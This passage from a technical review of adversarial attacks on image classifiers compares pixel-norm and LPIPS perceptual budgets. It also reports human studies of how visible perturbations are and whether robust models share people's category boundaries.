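Laidlaw and colleagues report higher success rates for the ResNet-50 (30.4%, 44.3% and 55.7%) because they include the 18.3% of images that the model misclassifies without an attack. The table excludes those mistakes, on the assumption that Laidlaw and colleagues tested the same model at all three budgets.

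An attacker who has the weights of an ordinary ViT succeeds on nearly every image with a budget of 2 grey levels. A larger budget makes the change easier to see, so it is worth using only when the attacker lacks the weights or the model is adversarially trained.

Against the robust ResNet-50, raising the budget from 2 to 4 levels fools another 17% of images and raises the share of changes that people see by 4 points. Going from 4 to 8 fools another 14% but raises that share by 29 points. Attacks on the robust XCiT probably gain more successes for each point of added visibility between 4 and 8, since their success rate rises by at least 19 points, but nobody in these studies measured how visible those perturbations are.

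The visibility figures at 2 to 8 levels come from perturbations computed on robust CNNs. They may not apply to ordinary ViTs, whose perturbations contain more smooth changes and sometimes a tile pattern along the patch borders. People might find either feature easier or harder to see than the fine noise that fools a CNN.

Laidlaw and colleagues also plotted success against visibility for all their attacks. Among those with a conventional limit, ℓ2 attacks succeeded most often at a given visibility. The ℓ2 radii were 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and participants called 8%, 12% and 51% of the pairs different, respectively. An ℓ2 change of 4.7 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image changes each value by about 3 grey levels.

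Each attack in the plot faced a model trained to resist it, so the plot compares pairs of attack and defence. The gap in accuracy between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks is far larger when both target the same model. The ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 55.7% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 4 levels, but only 3.7% under the ℓ2 attack with the middle radius. Participants noticed the two attacks about equally often, calling 11% of the ℓ∞ image pairs and 12% of the ℓ2 pairs different. Against this model, an attacker gains much more by switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 than by doubling ε.

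### Budgets measured in LPIPS

If LPIPS follows perception better than pixel norms do, researchers could limit attacks by LPIPS directly. The allowed set would then contain every image x with

‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where x₀ is the original. Such a budget can allow large changes in texture and only small ones in smooth areas, if the network's features respond to them as people do. It also covers changes that pixel norms handle badly, such as slightly bending the picture or shifting its colours.

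PGD becomes harder to run because both its gradient step and its projection relied on simple geometry. The set of allowed images is no longer a ball in pixel space and need not be convex, so several allowed images may be equally close to an image outside the set, and no formula finds them. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximate projections.

The first uses Newton's method. Let r be the amount by which the current image exceeds the limit, and ∇r the gradient of that amount with respect to the pixels. If r changed linearly, the shortest move that brought the image just inside the limit would be

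x ← x − (r + s) · ∇r / ‖∇r‖₂²,

where s = 0.01 is a small safety margin. Because r is not linear, the method repeats this update until the image is inside, usually two or three times. For example, if an image has an LPIPS of 0.60, the limit is 0.50 and the gradient has length 0.1, the first update has an ℓ2 length of 0.11 / 0.1 = 1.1. That is about 0.7 of a grey level per value in a 224 by 224 image.

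The second projection, bisection, moves the perturbed image back along the straight line to the original. It halves the search interval ten times to find a point where the LPIPS equals the limit. This takes 11 forward passes and no gradients, but another allowed image may be closer to the perturbed one.

The choice between bisection and Newton's method matters about as much as it did for ℓ1. On a model trained to resist perceptual attacks, the LPIPS version of PGD left 45.2% accuracy with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method when AlexNet was used to measure distance. When the attacked model was used instead, bisection was stronger, leaving 43.3% accuracy compared with 49.7%, so a researcher would have to try both.

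The attacker also chooses each step differently, to maximise g · δ while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ below the step size, where g is the gradient of the loss and J describes how the features respond to small pixel changes. The best direction is (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, which gives more weight to changes that raise the loss but barely move the features that LPIPS compares. Calculating the inverse exactly takes too much computation, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the direction with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve linear equations.

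Their strongest attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), projects the image back within the LPIPS limit only at the end. Before that, it subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever the image exceeds the limit, and raises the penalty tenfold if the result is still outside. With a limit of 0.5, LPA reduced the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 2.4%.

The model trained on perceptual attacks classified 32.5% of images correctly under every one of five other attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG-based, spatial and recolouring), compared with 0.5% for the model trained on ℓ∞ attacks and 12.3% for the one trained on ℓ2 attacks. But it was less accurate than the ℓ∞ model on clean images (72.6% compared with 81.7%) and under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 4 grey levels (45.0% compared with 55.7%). All of these models are ResNet-50s, so how well perceptual training works for ViTs is unknown.

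### Attacking the distance itself

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it is itself vulnerable to adversarial images. An attacker could look for an image that AlexNet places close to the original even though people see an obvious difference, and this visible attack would fall within the budget. An invisible change could also move AlexNet's features far enough to exceed the budget.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' viewer study, participants called 27% of the LPA pairs different at an LPIPS limit of 0.5, but only 9% of the pairs from the LPIPS version of PGD at the same limit. Even with half that limit, they called 14% of the LPA pairs different. LPA's thorough search may be finding changes that people see but the LPIPS features miss. Alternatively, the PGD version may have stopped well inside the limit, so that its images were closer to the originals. Comparing viewers' answers for images from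 both attacks with equal measured LPIPS would help decide between these explanations.

The correlation of 0.94 includes both perceptual attacks, so LPIPS did not fail completely when attackers optimised against it. An attack designed to make LPIPS fail could still succeed, and a correlation from seven existing attacks cannot rule this out. Pixel norms also miss some of what people see, as Sen and colleagues showed, but an attacker cannot alter them by changing a network's features.

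LPIPS limits are also harder to compare than grey levels. Laidlaw and colleagues found that AlexNet gives distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does. They left out the learned weights that the original LPIPS applies to the features. Their limit of 0.5 and Khanmohammadi and colleagues' average of 0.067 may therefore be on different scales, so the second group's images were not necessarily seven times closer to the originals.

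### Do robust models see what people see?

A person can notice a perturbation in an image of a cat and still see a cat. But if adversarial training gave models the same category boundaries as people, an image that fooled a robust model would also tend to look like the wrong class to a person, so the model's answer would be less clearly a mistake.

There is some evidence that images optimised on adversarially trained networks also influence people's behaviour. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments that found this. Its own study looked for images on which robust models and people disagree.

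The study used four ImageNet models (a ViT-B/16, a Swin-L and two CNNs), all adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 4 grey levels. For each pair of models, it searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one model confidently assigned to one class and the other model to another, such as a lion and a race car. It used 1,008 of these pictures. Sixty people chose between the two classes without a time limit, and ten of them judged each picture.

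Each participant's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, but matched each model's prediction only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance.

The experiment's design partly explains that result. The two models in each pair always gave opposite answers, and people could choose only between those two answers, so every choice agreed with exactly one model. Average agreement across the four models therefore had to be about 50%. One model could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. The pictures also show that each of the four models can be confidently wrong about images that people classify consistently.

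A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. Their outputs matched individual participants' responses 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust models therefore share some, but not all, of people's category boundaries.

The generated pictures had no original and no norm bound, so they do not show what people see in a photograph perturbed by 4 or 8 grey levels. The visibility figures allow a rough answer at 4 levels. An attack with that budget has a 42% success rate against the robust XCiT, but viewers saw a difference in only about 7% of pairs. People who see no difference between two photographs are unlikely to see a different animal in one of them, so they probably would not make most of the model's errors at this budget. At 16 levels and above, the changes are plain next to the original, so a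 study would have to ask people what the attacked photographs show.
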